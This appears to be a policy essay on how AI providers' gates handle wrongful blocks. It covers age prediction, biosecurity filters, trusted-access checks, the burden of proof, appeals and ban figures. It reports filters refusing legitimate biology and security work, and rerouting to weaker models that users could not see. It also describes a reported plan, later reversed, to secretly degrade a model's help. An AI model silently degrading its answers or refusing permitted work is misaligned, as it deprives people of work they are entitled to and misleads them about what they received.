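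Much of this also applies to AI. When a filter delays a vaccine project, the people who catch the disease in the meantime don't know the filter exists. Similarly, an adult may not notice that ChatGPT has moved him to the teenage version, though the harm to him is far smaller.

Many wrongly blocked users know they were blocked because they see a message saying so. They can complain in public, as biologists did when Fable 5 launched, and complaints can change policy. For example, people with AIDS knew that delays in drug approval were likely to kill them, and in 1988 activists besieged the FDA's headquarters. The agency formally created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases in 1992.

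In biology, misses are hard to see as well. Nobody can identify anyone who died in an outbreak that a chatbot helped cause, or anyone who survived because a filter prevented one. At present, the only identifiable people on either side are frustrated researchers. Public pressure for caution in biosecurity filters may therefore be too weak now, and it would probably become too strong after a first attack. The drug comparison fits age gates better, because the teenagers in the lawsuits are identifiable.

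A dying patient who takes an unproven drug mostly risks his own life and can consent to that, but a wrongly answered request about a virus endangers strangers who never agreed to the risk. This difference justifies more caution with such requests than a drug regulator needs with a willing patient.

### Researchers' accounts

A researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines has described asking three AI systems for help. The researcher wanted to use the genomes of virus strains circulating in Nigeria to predict which fragments a vaccine should show to the immune system. By this account, ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, while the Chinese model DeepSeek helped with the design. The researcher was then ready to attach the fragments to bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) and test them as a vaccine.

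This is one person's testimony, and it doesn't include the prompts or the answers. If it is accurate, the two filters delayed the work but didn't stop it, and they would have at most delayed a bad actor who knew about DeepSeek. The filters may have been working as intended, since Lassa virus requires the highest level of laboratory containment and a cautious filter will tend to block work on it. But Lassa fever is endemic in West Africa, so a rule that looks neutral in California most affects scientists who study the diseases around them.

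The second account is from an academic who appears to work in Brazil, posting in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. The academic had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight before an August deadline, and it stopped with a message suggesting that eligible researchers apply for trusted access. The academic had reported much the same problem a year earlier, and argues that such limits add a barrier in countries where equipment and software are already scarce.

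Others in the thread said they couldn't follow the suggestion. A virologist in Taiwan, who pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, said the filter blocked a question about whether infected cells change their acidity. An American doctoral student in immunology, whose department pays for an individual subscription, offered to submit to a background check every year. A diabetes researcher complained of delays at every step and planned to go back to Claude.

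Complaints like these can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest who it affects. Most of the people complaining pay for accounts outside the institutional agreements that OpenAI's life-science programme requires.

### Equal error rates and equal precision

There are two common ways to define equal treatment of user groups. Equal error rates means that the chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate user is the same in each group, and so is the chance of letting through someone the gate should stop. Equal precision means that a flag is right equally often in each group. A gate generally can't achieve both if the proportion of people it should stop differs between groups.

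Take an age gate that catches 80% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults in two groups of 1,000 users:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 200 | 100 |
| Adults | 800 | 900 |
| Minors caught | 160 | 80 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 40 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 64% |

The error rates are the same in both groups, but a flag is less reliable in group B because it has fewer minors and more adults. To reach 80% precision in group B while still catching 80 minors, the gate could wrongly restrict at most 20 of the group's adults, or 2.2%. Adults in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly restricted as adults in group B.

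The conflict follows from a short formula:

odds that a flag is right = (minors / adults) × (catch rate / wrongful-block rate)

The odds that a flagged user is a minor depend on the group's ratio of minors to adults and on the gate's two error rates. If both error rates are the same in two groups, the odds can match only if the groups have the same ratio of minors to adults. The exceptions are trivial or unattainable, such as a gate that never flags an adult.

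For access, the wrongful-block rate matters more than precision. An honest virologist wants to know how likely the filter is to block her, even if most of the other people it blocks are dangerous. The miss rate matters to the people a gate protects, such as the East African girls whom some face-scanning software wrongly let through far more often than other children. Precision matters to whoever decides what should follow a flag, because a flag is weak grounds for closing an account if most flags in a group are wrong.

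Equal wrongful-block rates are a poor goal on their own. A company could equalise the rates for virologists and accountants by blocking accountants at random, which would help nobody. A single probability threshold for everyone will produce unequal rates, because harmless virology resembles dangerous virology more than bookkeeping does. It makes more sense to limit how often each group's legitimate requests are blocked, with a separate limit for every group, including small ones.

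### Ways to shift the cost

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it. That party differs from gate to gate. An adult wrongly given the teenage version can often fix the mistake with a selfie, which may take less effort than building a better age model. A virologist whose work triggers the filter all day can't fix the mistake, because only the provider can retrain the filter. For a dangerous request, the attacker could avoid the harm at no expense, but damages won't deter him, so that leaves the provider or the company that sells him DNA to bear the cost.

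In practice, courts would mostly hear about misses. Liability for misses alone raises m and makes gates stricter, so it would have to come with liability for wrongful blocks. Those claims would be numerous and small, and each would require a court to decide whether the request was legitimate, which the classifier couldn't do. Legal risk may also drive smaller companies out of the market, as Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) warns. In the same article, the law professor Jess Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them. Limiting liability in such cases would reduce the pressure to make gates stricter, but if courts judge "reasonable" only by what a safeguard lets through, an overly strict filter remains the safest choice.

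A second option is for providers to pay for verification and open it to individuals. For the doctoral student's yearly check, the provider could cover the documents and the review. But a provider that pays for every applicant has a reason to accept fewer applications, as banks do with charities that are expensive to vet. Free applications would also attract more impostors.

Providers could instead give users an automatic credit for each wrongful block. At $2 each, a million wrongful blocks would cost $2 million, and the managers who set the threshold would see that figure in their budget. Anthropic does the reverse by charging for some blocked biology requests. The best objection to credits is that paying for every flag would reward people for probing the filter. The provider could pay only after a reviewer has judged the request harmless, but the reviews might cost more than the credits.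 A $2 credit also wouldn't compensate a user for a missed grant deadline, let alone a patient still waiting for a vaccine.

Public access programmes would move part of the cost to taxpayers. A science agency or a group of universities could vet researchers once, buy access to the less restricted models and run them on shared, supervised computers. This would help people like the virologist in Taiwan, whose university can't afford an institutional account. But taxpayers would be paying to fix a problem created by the providers' gates, and researchers would depend on a government's view of who deserves access. The June export order showed how quickly a government can exclude people by nationality. An American programme might well leave out foreign laboratories, and the Lassa researcher would then need Nigeria to negotiate its own programme.

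## Who should have to prove what?

Credits and liability rules shift the loss from an error after it has happened. Rules about proof take effect earlier, by determining who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Whoever bears the burden of production has to supply evidence or lose by default. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker isn't convinced after seeing the evidence. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker has to be.

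Every AI gate already has rules about who must prove what, though companies rarely describe them that way. A user whose age is in doubt gets the teenage version, a biology question that is in doubt goes to a weaker model, and an applicant without the right documents doesn't get trusted access. The user loses each time, but an adult can usually remove the doubt with a passport, while a biologist has nothing to submit that would get her question to the stronger model.

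### The gatekeeper's burden and the user's

Whoever imposes a gate should have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify its errors. The individual may then have to show that she is entitled to pass. Even if she can do that easily, the gate may not be justified. Showing an ID may take only a minute, for example, but that time is wasted if the gate stops hardly any minors.

American courts have argued over both burdens. The constitutional limits they apply bind governments, so the cases below don't impose duties on private companies. They are still useful models because judges had to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake and explain why.

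In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The sites must use a government ID or records of transactions, such as a mortgage. All nine justices agreed that Texas may keep such material from children and that adults have a right to see much of it. They disagreed about what Texas had to prove. The six-justice majority asked whether the law advanced an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas therefore didn't have to show that less restrictive methods, such as filtering software on children's devices, would work less well. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have required that showing, and thought Texas might well succeed.

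The Supreme Court's ruling in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* doesn't settle much about chatbots. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes the ruling, notes that its reasoning covers only certain sexual material. The ruling leaves open whether a state could require an ID before a chatbot discusses depression.

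Kagan's question is the better one to ask of an AI company, because the company can often build a less restrictive gate and measure how well it works. Anthropic could have defended Fable 5's original biology filter at launch because it had nothing more precise ready, but by the end of August that defense no longer held. A gate that was justified at launch may therefore become unjustified within months, even if the gate itself hasn't changed.

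A provider should have to show how much its gate catches when testers try to evade it, and how often it stops legitimate users in each group it affects. It should also explain why a narrower gate or a milder consequence would be much less effective. For a biosecurity filter, the provider needs evidence that the blocked help isn't freely available from other models.

The provider should repeat this review whenever it substantially changes the model or the filter, and at least every six months or so, because open models improve even if the provider changes nothing. An overdue review shouldn't switch off a biosecurity filter, since the public would then bear the risk of the provider's lateness. It would be better to make the provider refund blocked requests until it finishes the review.

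The public can safely see the wrongful-block rates. But an attacker could use a list of the topics a filter handles worst to choose what to ask, so that list should go to a regulator or to outside evaluators who keep the details secret and publish a verdict. A government that imposes a gate, as the Commerce Department did in June, should have the same duty. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't excuse a government from proving its case.

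### Matching the standard to the stakes

A company cannot prove that its filter has prevented a catastrophe, and it can rarely prove that a particular user would have caused one. Courts face a similar difficulty when deciding whether to confine someone who might be dangerous.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked the state to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so they share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all the risk.

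For commitment, the Court required clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones. It thought the civil standard too weak because a person wrongly confined loses far more than the state does when it wrongly leaves someone free. But it thought the criminal standard too strict because psychiatrists might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is dangerous.

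Courts avoid putting numbers on these standards. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that some people loosely equate clear and convincing evidence with a 75% probability, and uses 95% to illustrate proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the cost formula, a 75% standard is right if a wrongful block is three times as bad as a miss, and a 95% standard is right if it is 19 times as bad. A biosecurity filter that acts on a probability of one in 10,000 applies a far lower standard than either.

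Such a low standard may be reasonable for a fallback, which does little harm to most honest users, but it is much harder to defend for closing an account. The filter has already withheld the dangerous answer, so a ban prevents only the harm the person might do with later requests, and an honest user who is banned loses everything else she uses the model for. A provider could therefore divert a request on slight suspicion but require clear and convincing evidence before banning anyone.

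The justices also considered how easily others could correct a mistaken commitment, since doctors and relatives continue to observe the patient. ChatGPT's age gate has a weak equivalent of this check, because OpenAI updates its predictions and can move an account back to the adult version. A biology question that goes to a weaker model is not reviewed again. A provider should need more evidence before restricting access when anyone is less likely to notice an error later.

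### Proving a negative

California once gave veterans a property tax exemption but refused it to anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by unlawful means. Claimants had to sign a declaration that they did not advocate this. If the tax assessor still had doubts, the veteran had to remove them. Several veterans crossed out the declaration and lost the exemption.

In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California could deny a property tax exemption to veterans whose advocacy was criminal, but held that the state had to prove the advocacy. A veteran could hardly prove that he had never said something. The Court also worried about lawful speech close to the line, because a man who has to prove that his speech is lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than he would if the state had to prove it unlawful.

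A virologist may react to a filter in the same way. If she learns that certain words trigger it, she may avoid a whole topic, including questions the filter would have allowed. The provider never receives those questions, so they don't appear in its wrongful-block rate.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a man had shown a film in his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway for not applying. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected.

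One of the Court's reasons was that "the censor's business is to censor", which makes a censor less sensitive to free expression than a court. An AI company's safety team has a similar bias if managers judge it only by what gets past the filter. The Court also said that a cinema owner's stake in one film may be too small to justify a long legal fight. A single chatbot answer is usually worth much less than a film, so if users have to contest every block, most wrongful blocks will stand.

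These cases still leave room for requiring proof from some people. In *Speiser*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished earlier decisions allowing loyalty oaths for public employees and union officers, who could misuse their positions to endanger others. Trusted access looks more like such a position than like a tax exemption. It seems fair to ask an applicant for Mythos to show why she should have access, but unfair to ask that of a student with a question about cell division. The distinction is harder to draw when the general model is itself powerful enough to be dangerous, as Anthropic concluded about Fable 5.

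### Deterring harm and chilling honest work

Kaplow thinks lawyers are wrong to set a standard of proof without considering how the decision will affect people's welfare. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers what surgery would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one, not just whether the disease is more than 50% likely. For licences, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct, Kaplow arrives at essentially the cost formula described earlier.

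Kaplow's analysis of sanctions for past conduct also covers how the standard of proof affects people's behavior before they reach the decision-maker. A low standard deters some harmful acts and discourages some harmless ones. How low it should be depends partly on how many people considering each kind of act are close to giving up. If dangerous users are determined and honest ones are easily discouraged, the gatekeeper should need strong evidence to refuse access.

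The number of wrongful blocks can rise even when a provider demands stronger evidence before blocking a request. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of harmless virology requests, and virologists, annoyed by the blocks, send only 200 a day. That makes 40 wrongful blocks. The provider then demands stronger evidence, the rate falls to 10%, and the virologists return with 800 requests a day. Wrongful blocks rise to 80, but 720 requests get through instead of 160. If the provider reported only the number of wrongful blocks, this improvement would look like a failure.

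The cost of applying matters too. As Kaplow points out, people apply for permission only if it is worth enough to them, given the chance of refusal. With a chance of success q, a benefit B and a cost of applying c, a person applies only if

q × B > c

Suppose an application takes ten hours and half of the honest applicants succeed. A scientist will apply only if access is worth more than 20 hours of her time. A doctoral student with one small question won't apply, so she won't appear in the refusal statistics. A well-funded attacker who wants months of access will still spend the ten hours.

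Requiring burdensome proof therefore selects for people who strongly want access, including some who want it for harmful purposes. It works better against attackers who need thousands of accounts, like the resellers described earlier, because they have to repeat the process for each account.

### Three rules, three gates

A precautionary rule puts the burden on the user to prove that access is safe. A liberty rule puts it on the gatekeeper to prove that access is dangerous. A third possibility is to place the burden on whoever can prove the point most cheaply. Here is roughly what each rule would do at each gate:

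| | User proves safety | Gatekeeper proves danger | Cheapest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate | Every adult shows proof of age | The gate restricts only probable minors | The provider estimates age, then flagged adults show proof |
| Biosecurity filter | The filter blocks almost all biology | The filter blocks almost nothing | The provider assesses the topic, and the user shows her job and approvals |
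| Identity check | Nobody can fully satisfy it | Almost everyone gets in | The applicant proves who she is, and the provider monitors use |

Precaution is workable for age because governments already record dates of birth, so users can prove their age with a document and without explaining what they want to ask. No document can prove peaceful intent, because even if a biologist shows that she works on vaccines, someone building a weapon could have the same job. Someone who thinks the possible catastrophe is bad enough may still accept a rule that requires proof of peaceful intent. Since no honest user could satisfy it, that rule would amount to a ban on biology questions, and the provider should defend it as a ban.

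The liberty rule fails in the opposite direction. If one biology request in a million is dangerous, a request would have to look about a million times more typical of dangerous users than of innocent ones before a filter could call it probably dangerous. Anyone who phrased a harmful request as vaccine research would get through. The rule does less damage at the age gate, where one user in nine is a minor, because evidence eight times more typical of minors than of adults is enough to make it 50% likely that a user is a minor. But if missing a minor is worse than mistaking an adult for one, a 50% threshold would let too many minors through.

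The idea behind the third rule also appears in *Speiser*, where the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an older case about criminal trials. It accepted that a burden may shift to a defendant who has better "opportunities for knowledge", as long as this doesn't subject him to hardship or oppression. At an age gate, the adult is usually in a better position than the provider to know their own age. But only the provider knows how its filter performs, so the provider should have to prove how well it works.

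Finding the least burdensome option requires counting the burden on everyone. If ChatGPT's gate wrongly flagged 5% of its roughly 800 million adult users, and each needed three minutes to verify, they would spend a total of two million hours. Improving the classifier might be less of a burden overall. Proof is difficult for an adult without documents, so the provider should accept weaker evidence from her or give her the benefit of the doubt.

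In biology, the burden of proof can be divided between the provider and the user. The provider can more easily find out whether textbooks already contain the answer. A researcher can show where she works and, if her institution's biosafety committee has already approved the experiment, she can show that too. She can't prove what she will do with the answer. It makes sense for the provider to refuse because of that doubt on the few topics where one answer could contribute to mass death, and to answer despite it on all others.

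### The price of proof

The majority in *Paxton* called proof of age a "modest burden", and financially it is. A lower court had found that checks would cost a website at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, or 40 cents each. At that price, OpenAI would pay $16 million to check 40 million wrongly flagged adults and $320 million to check all 800 million.

Users mostly give up privacy. Kagan objected that proving one's age online isn't like showing an ID at the door of a club, because the visitor reveals her identity along with her viewing habits. The website might sell that information, lose it to a hacker, or have to hand it over in a lawsuit. A chatbot's records can reveal even more, since people ask about their illnesses and marriages.

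OpenAI reduces this risk in several ways. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and doesn't pass it on to OpenAI, and users may cover the ID number before photographing the document. But people who don't want software to predict their age from their behavior can avoid it only by verifying their age with a selfie or ID, which is also intrusive.

Some of the difficulty comes from rules that aren't needed to establish age. OpenAI accepts residency permits and employment authorization cards, which helps immigrants, but the document has to be valid. If that excludes expired passports, a 60-year-old could fail for lack of a current document, although her date of birth hasn't changed. Old photographs are harder to match, and a discarded passport may be easier for a thief to get, but these reasons for the rule are weaker when the only question is whether a person is over 18.

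The Court's majority dismissed privacy concerns partly because websites and their verification companies have "every incentive" to reassure users. Yet in October 2025, the chat platform Discord revealed that hackers had broken into an outside company's customer support system. According to SecurityWeek, about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, and the hackers claimed to have more than two million such photos. They also took names, email addresses, billing information and messages.

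The outside company had used the IDs to review appeals of age decisions, so the victims were people who had appealed. Any adult whom Discord had wrongly judged to be a minor was harmed first by that mistake and then by the leak of the ID they had sent to correct it. Fortune (2026) quotes Discord as blaming the vendor, 5CA, and denying that Discord itself was breached, but that doesn't help anyone whose passport photo is for sale.

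A larger breach followed in 2026 at IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that a criminal marketplace advertised more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian licences. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, puts the total, including other documents, at 170 million. IDScan has so far confirmed a much smaller theft, telling state authorities that hackers had taken at least 13 to 15 million licences and that its investigation was continuing, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*.

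In *Paxton*, the majority treated online checks as a modern version of showing an ID in person, and Kagan replied that a glance at the door is much less intrusive. The IDScan breach weakens the comparison both sides relied on, because the person at the door may now be making a permanent copy. IDScan's customers scan IDs at the door, and the company stored the scans in its cloud.

Deleting documents early limits the damage from a breach. If a company checks a million people a month and deletes their documents after seven days, a thief who copies everything at one moment gets about 230,000 people's documents, compared with 60 million if the company keeps them for five years. Deletion is less effective against an intruder who stays, because he can copy each new document as it arrives and would collect about three million in three months. Whittaker reports that the IDScan breach lasted at least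 several months, so a seven-day limit would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

### Proving one fact at a time

Documents are safest when the gatekeeper never receives them. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that protect privacy. These credentials can prove a single attribute, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

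In a typical design, a government office or a bank checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When a website has to confirm that she is over 18, the phone sends only the statement that she is, with a mathematical proof that this follows from a credential the issuer signed. The website can check the proof using the issuer's published key, without contacting the issuer. It never receives her name or date of birth, and it holds no identity documents that a hacker could steal.

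This would also remove the need for a challenge age of 25, because a 19-year-old with a credential passes as easily as her grandmother.

The issuer still holds personal records that someone could steal, and a person without documents still needs somebody to vouch for her. Protecting privacy can also make fraud harder to prevent. If the phone sends the same code to every website, the websites can combine their records and track the user across sites. If it sends a completely new proof each time, one adult could unlock accounts for hundreds of teenagers and nobody would notice. A compromise is to give each website its own permanent code for each person. The website can then spot repeated use, though it can also connect all of that person's visits.

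Credentials of this kind can help with part of a trusted access check. A university could sign a statement that a researcher works in its virology department, and a biosafety committee could sign another saying it has approved her project until June. She could then prove both facts to an AI company without sending her passport or employment contract. This might be especially useful to researchers who pay for their own accounts because their universities have no agreement with the company.

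But an issuer can't look up a person's purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that the ambiguity of security requests has made good-faith work harder, and a signed job title doesn't remove that ambiguity. The committee can confirm that it approved a project on bird flu, but not that a particular question belongs to that project or that the researcher won't use the answer for something else. A military institute could also sign for its scientists as easily as a children's hospital could, so the AI company would still have to decide whose signatures to trust.

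## What can notice and appeal repair?

However a company divides the burden of proof, its gates will block some people by mistake. An appeal gives those people a second test. If an age gate wrongly restricts 1,000 adults, 20% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, then 160 regain access and 840 stay restricted. Perfect reviewers would restore access to only 40 more, because the other 800 did not appeal.

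Before anyone can win an appeal, they have to notice the restriction and decide to contest it:

share repaired = share who notice × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

Because these shares multiply, the lowest one has the most room to improve. It probably differs between the gates, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Gate | Notice | Appeal, if they notice | Succeed in time, if they appeal | Repaired, out of 1,000 |
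|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate | 30% | 50% | 90% | 135 |
| Biosecurity filter | 95% | 50% | 1% | 5 |
| Identity check | 100% | 60% | 20% | 120 |

At this age gate, telling every restricted adult about the restriction would raise the number of mistakes corrected from 135 to 450, while perfect reviewers would raise it only to 150. A biologist usually sees that the filter has fired, but an appeal is unlikely to get her an answer while she still needs it. A rejected applicant for trusted access knows about the rejection and often cares enough to try again, so repair depends mostly on whether the second decision differs from the first.

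An appeal also releases some people the gate was right to stop. The invented age gate from earlier caught 80 minors and restricted 45 adults. Loosening its threshold to 0.7 would free 30 of those adults but release 20 minors, or 1.5 adults per minor. Suppose the company instead keeps the threshold, and everyone the gate flags takes a document check that 90% of the adults and 5% of the minors pass. That would free about 40 adults and release four minors, or about ten adults per minor.

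The document check does better because it adds evidence the classifier didn't have. A reviewer who only rereads the same prompt will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### Restrictions that users couldn't see

In February 2026, some people who had chosen OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex received answers from the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI had disclosed the policy in the model's system card. One classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, a second model rated their risk, and OpenAI routed "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". When it announced its trusted access programme, OpenAI warned only that security work "may be impacted" while it calibrated its classifiers.

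A careful reader could therefore have learned that rerouting existed, but not that it had just happened to her. On 12 February a subscriber noticed that the model had slowed down, switched on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the log. The subscriber posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, where a later comment says the rerouting returned even after an identity check. One log can't show how many people were affected. But according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, notifications of rerouting would be added throughout Codex, which implies that they had been missing.

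The notices existed by the end of April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide for developers, describes one that appears in the product. It also says that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the older model, and mentions a developer who was flagged during routine work on a user interface.

OpenAI's tests suggest that such mistakes were common in borderline work. On examples chosen for their difficulty, only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the answers flagged by the second model belonged to the restricted categories. Ordinary traffic contains a different mix, so these figures don't show what share of reroutings were mistaken. But they suggest that security researchers, whose work is often borderline, had good reason to want a notice.

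Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 went further. The system card published with the model on 9 June said that Anthropic would weaken Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or systems that train them. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, users would not see this and no other model would take over. Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training.

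Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits could have weakened the responses to up to 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than 0.1%, which would make the affected share smaller.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said in a statement reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a fallback to an Opus model instead, and its changelog recorded the change.

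A mistake by the hidden version would have done more harm than a mistaken refusal. An engineer whom the classifier wrongly flagged could have spent days testing deliberately weakened advice and then blamed her own code. If she had complained, her complaint would have looked like any other about a bad answer, so Anthropic would have had trouble learning that its classifier was wrong.

Making the limits visible may also have a drawback, since Anthropic told Fortune that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But when users can see a false positive, they can report it and take the question elsewhere.

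A notice can also reach a program instead of a person. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the software recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer. Anthropic sends companies that build products on Claude a code explaining why the model stopped, but the code arrives with the signal that normally means success, so their software may overlook it.

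### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for the second half of 2025, and its July update, Anthropic (2026), gives those for the first half of 2026. The last three rows are calculated from them:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
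| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

None of these percentages is the wrongful-ban rate. The 0.37% counts only people who appealed and won, so it is roughly a minimum for that rate, assuming reviewers restored only accounts that Anthropic had banned by mistake. The 10.6% applies only to people who appealed, who may be more likely than other banned users to be innocent, or may just be more persistent.

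The same published totals are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. In two hypothetical cases, 52,500 wrongly banned people appeal in the first half of 2026 and 80% of them win, which produces the 42,000 reversals. If every wrongly banned person appealed, there were 52,500 wrongful bans, or 0.5% of all bans. If only 5% appealed, there were about 1.05 million, or 9%.

The share of bans that people appeal also depends on which accounts are banned. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage rules and for opening accounts in countries it doesn't serve. A reseller who runs thousands of accounts may abandon them when Anthropic closes them. That would lower the share of bans appealed, but it wouldn't be evidence of how Anthropic treats ordinary customers.

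Between the two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them or more lenient. Timing could also distort the comparison, because staff may decide a June appeal in July. A breakdown by type of violation would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic does not provide one.

Anthropic publishes totals of bans, appeals and reversals, but OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable ones for ChatGPT and Gemini. Anthropic therefore looks worse than its rivals only because it has disclosed its figures. Those figures also leave out fallbacks and refusals, which probably outnumber bans.

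### The routes compared

A user's chance of correcting a mistake depends heavily on which gate made it:

| Restriction | What the user can do | Speed | Reasons given | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's teenage version | Submit a selfie or ID | Probably minutes | The assigned age category | Persona, which OpenAI chose |
| Biology fallback on Claude | Send feedback, or apply for verification | No ruling on the blocked request | A notice of the switch | Anthropic |
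| Cut-off from OpenAI's cyber models through the API | Contact support | Seven days at most, if no new flags follow | An error code | OpenAI |
| Ban from Claude | Fill in a form | No stated deadline | No promise of specific reasons | Anthropic |
| Loss of individual Daybreak access | Fix the problem and regain approval | No stated deadline | The requirement the user no longer meets | OpenAI |

The age check is the best of these for adults who are able and willing to take it. It is quick, and they don't need to know why the model flagged them as possible minors, because a passport is enough to prove their age.

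The biology route is hardly an appeal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help the company narrow its safeguards, and invites life-science organisations to apply for verification. Neither reporting nor verification reopens the blocked request, and a researcher with no organisation to apply through may have only the feedback button.

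OpenAI has a similar gap. It uses notices to tell GPT-5.6 users that an automated check is running, and says that seeing one doesn't mean they broke a rule. But a high volume of flagged requests can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, including questions about other subjects, and a thumbs-down doesn't immediately lift them. A user whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked can write to support with the time, the exact message and the request ID, so that staff can at least find the decision.

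Developers who use OpenAI's cyber models through the API can temporarily lose access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, those who think this was a mistake can contact support if they can't wait for the seven-day period to end. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may, after warnings and human review, cut off one user instead of the whole company. Without those identifiers, 500 colleagues could lose access because of one employee's requests.

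Bans matter most, and the process for appealing them is among the least certain. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and complete a form, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. The form goes to the Safeguards team, which also designs the systems that detect violations. The team knows these systems well but may be reluctant to conclude that its own work is failing. Banned users can still log in to export their data, with some exceptions, so people who are wrongly banned don't necessarily lose years of notes.

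Trusted access is the only case where a company promises a specific reason. When a Daybreak member loses approval because of a change in plan or security settings, OpenAI tells them to check the notice for the requirement that changed and then correct it. A missing security key is easy to explain and correct, but a refusal based on a reviewer's doubts about someone's motives would be harder to explain.

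None of these routes leads to a reviewer whom the company doesn't employ or choose.

### How much procedure does each gate warrant?

American courts have a test for deciding how much process is enough. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from medical reports that he could work. He had been able to respond in writing, but he would get a hearing only after the payments stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

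- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The Court thought a hearing would add fairly little, because doctors' written reports usually decided such cases. Eldridge would also get his back payments if he won. The Court had earlier required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, since someone with no other income might not be able to wait.

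Both sides in *Mathews* cited the government's reversal statistics. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a late stage. The Court found these figures relevant but not decisive, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's figures.

The test binds governments, not AI companies, but its factors suggest different procedures for different gates. At an age gate, most adults lose little, errors may affect millions, and a document check costs less than a dollar. These factors favour notifying everyone the gate restricts and offering them an immediate check. A human hearing would add little, except for people who can't prove their age with a document.

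For a biology fallback, the loss from one blocked question is usually small, and a reviewer reading the same words may do no better than the filter. The loss becomes large when the filter stops the same virologist every day. It would therefore make more sense to review her project once, using evidence from her institution, than to review each question. The block should stay in place during the review because a company can't take back a dangerous answer. But the company can't compensate her later, as back payments could compensate Eldridge, so a slow review harms her more than the delay harmed him.

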